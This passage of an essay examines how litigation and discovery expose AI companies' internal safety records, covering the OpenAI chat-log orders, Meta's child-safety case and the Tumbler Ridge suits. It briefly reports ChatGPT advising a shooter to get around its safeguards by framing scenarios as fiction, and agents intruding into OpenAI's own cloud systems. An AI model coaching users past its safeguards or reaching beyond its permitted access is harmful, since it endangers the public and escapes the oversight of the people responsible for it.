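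OpenAI argued that its users had no stake in the case and no chance to defend their information. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary that took OpenAI's side, doubted that removing identifying details could keep the conversations private. The worry is fair, because someone who mentions their illness, job and small town may be recognisable without a name.

In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. He called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards protected them: the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI would remove personal details, and the protective order restricted who could read what remained. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, as the National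 Law Review reported. This last point is the weakest, since people who confide in a chatbot don't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read what they wrote.

The ruling was still probably right, because OpenAI's filter would have let the company decide what was relevant. METR found that such a selection can leave out a lot even when nobody is cheating. Privacy would be a much smaller obstacle in a suit over a failed safety test, because the transcripts of a test like ExploitGym record what agents did rather than customers' private lives.

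### Safety records that became public

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The case later produced some of the best public evidence of how a large company overrode its safety staff on an AI product. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages in a newly public court filing. They showed that Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in early 2024 to letting adults use chatbots that played romantic characters under 18. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the product's managers had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

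Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and a colleague's second-hand account of Zuckerberg's decision is weaker evidence than a message from him would be. But unlike the policy document leaked to Reuters in 2025, the messages showed that employees had warned against the company's plans and who had reportedly overruled them. The messages took about two years to become public, even though the case had already begun when they were written. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million.

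Other states settled with Meta in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, making many claims similar to those against Meta. If those cases proceed, they could expose OpenAI's messages about its safeguards in the same way.

Evidence about OpenAI has come out faster in the lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on February 10, 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government accuse OpenAI of negligence. The company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter opened another.

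OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province wanted the logs released. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law on stored communications applied to ChatGPT. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. Mother Jones had reported, for instance, that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction.

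She ordered the release for December 8, ten months after the shooting. It will exclude conversations containing tactical advice or instructions for making weapons while the parties work out a narrow proposal for sealing them. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous transcripts, and it shows that a court can publish some of the evidence without publishing all of it.

The logs should show how ChatGPT responded to someone planning violence, but not why OpenAI's staff decided against calling the police. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that about a dozen employees had known about the account and that some had wanted to report it. Their messages to each other would be the best evidence of that decision, and the plaintiffs can demand them in discovery.

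### What discovery reaches and what it misses

Discovery can reach internal messages that OpenAI doesn't show its outside assessors. In October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about how it trained its models and why it deleted a collection of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). OpenAI had claimed they were confidential legal communications, but she found most contained no legal advice. The court later ruled that OpenAI had also given up its privilege over discussions with its lawyers about the deletion (Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). A company that lets its lawyers run an internal investigation can't be certain the results will stay secret.

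Getting evidence through lawsuits is expensive and slow. O'Brien and Noveck reported that The Times has spent more than $28 million on its suits against AI companies. Its case against OpenAI had not reached trial almost three years after it began. Injured people can often find a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages, but only if the damages are likely to be large.

A lawsuit also requires that someone was harmed. No outsider had obvious grounds to sue over the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems. The same is true of most near misses, even though they may be the best warning of a disaster.

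A plaintiff can request only evidence relevant to its claim. The Times's lawyers can ask how OpenAI copied articles, but they have no reason to receive the results of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. If they found such a result by accident, the protective order would probably stop them from giving it to a safety researcher. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure did produce sworn testimony from co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a 52-page memo criticising Altman that he had written for board members in 2023. The testimony became public in 2025 because Altman's conduct was relevant to Musk's case and Musk could afford to sue.

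There is good evidence that some companies also respond to the threat of discovery by writing less down. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the government's competition case over Google's search engine, wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had let employees' chats auto-delete after 24 hours and had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability.

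Neither case concerned tests of an AI model, but both companies now build AI models. The damage is likely to be greatest in the records METR never got, such as an engineer's blunt reply to an alert. Transcripts and monitoring alerts are safer because software creates them automatically and engineers need them to fix the model.

Good records can also help a company in court. Rao and Crudo suggest that developers document their training data because, in a copyright case against Meta, the judge accepted the company's description of its data in place of some of the raw files. That gives companies a reason to keep technical records, but little reason to write down an employee's doubts. Courts can punish a company for destroying messages it had a duty to keep, but they can do little when managers deliberately talk in person to avoid creating a record.
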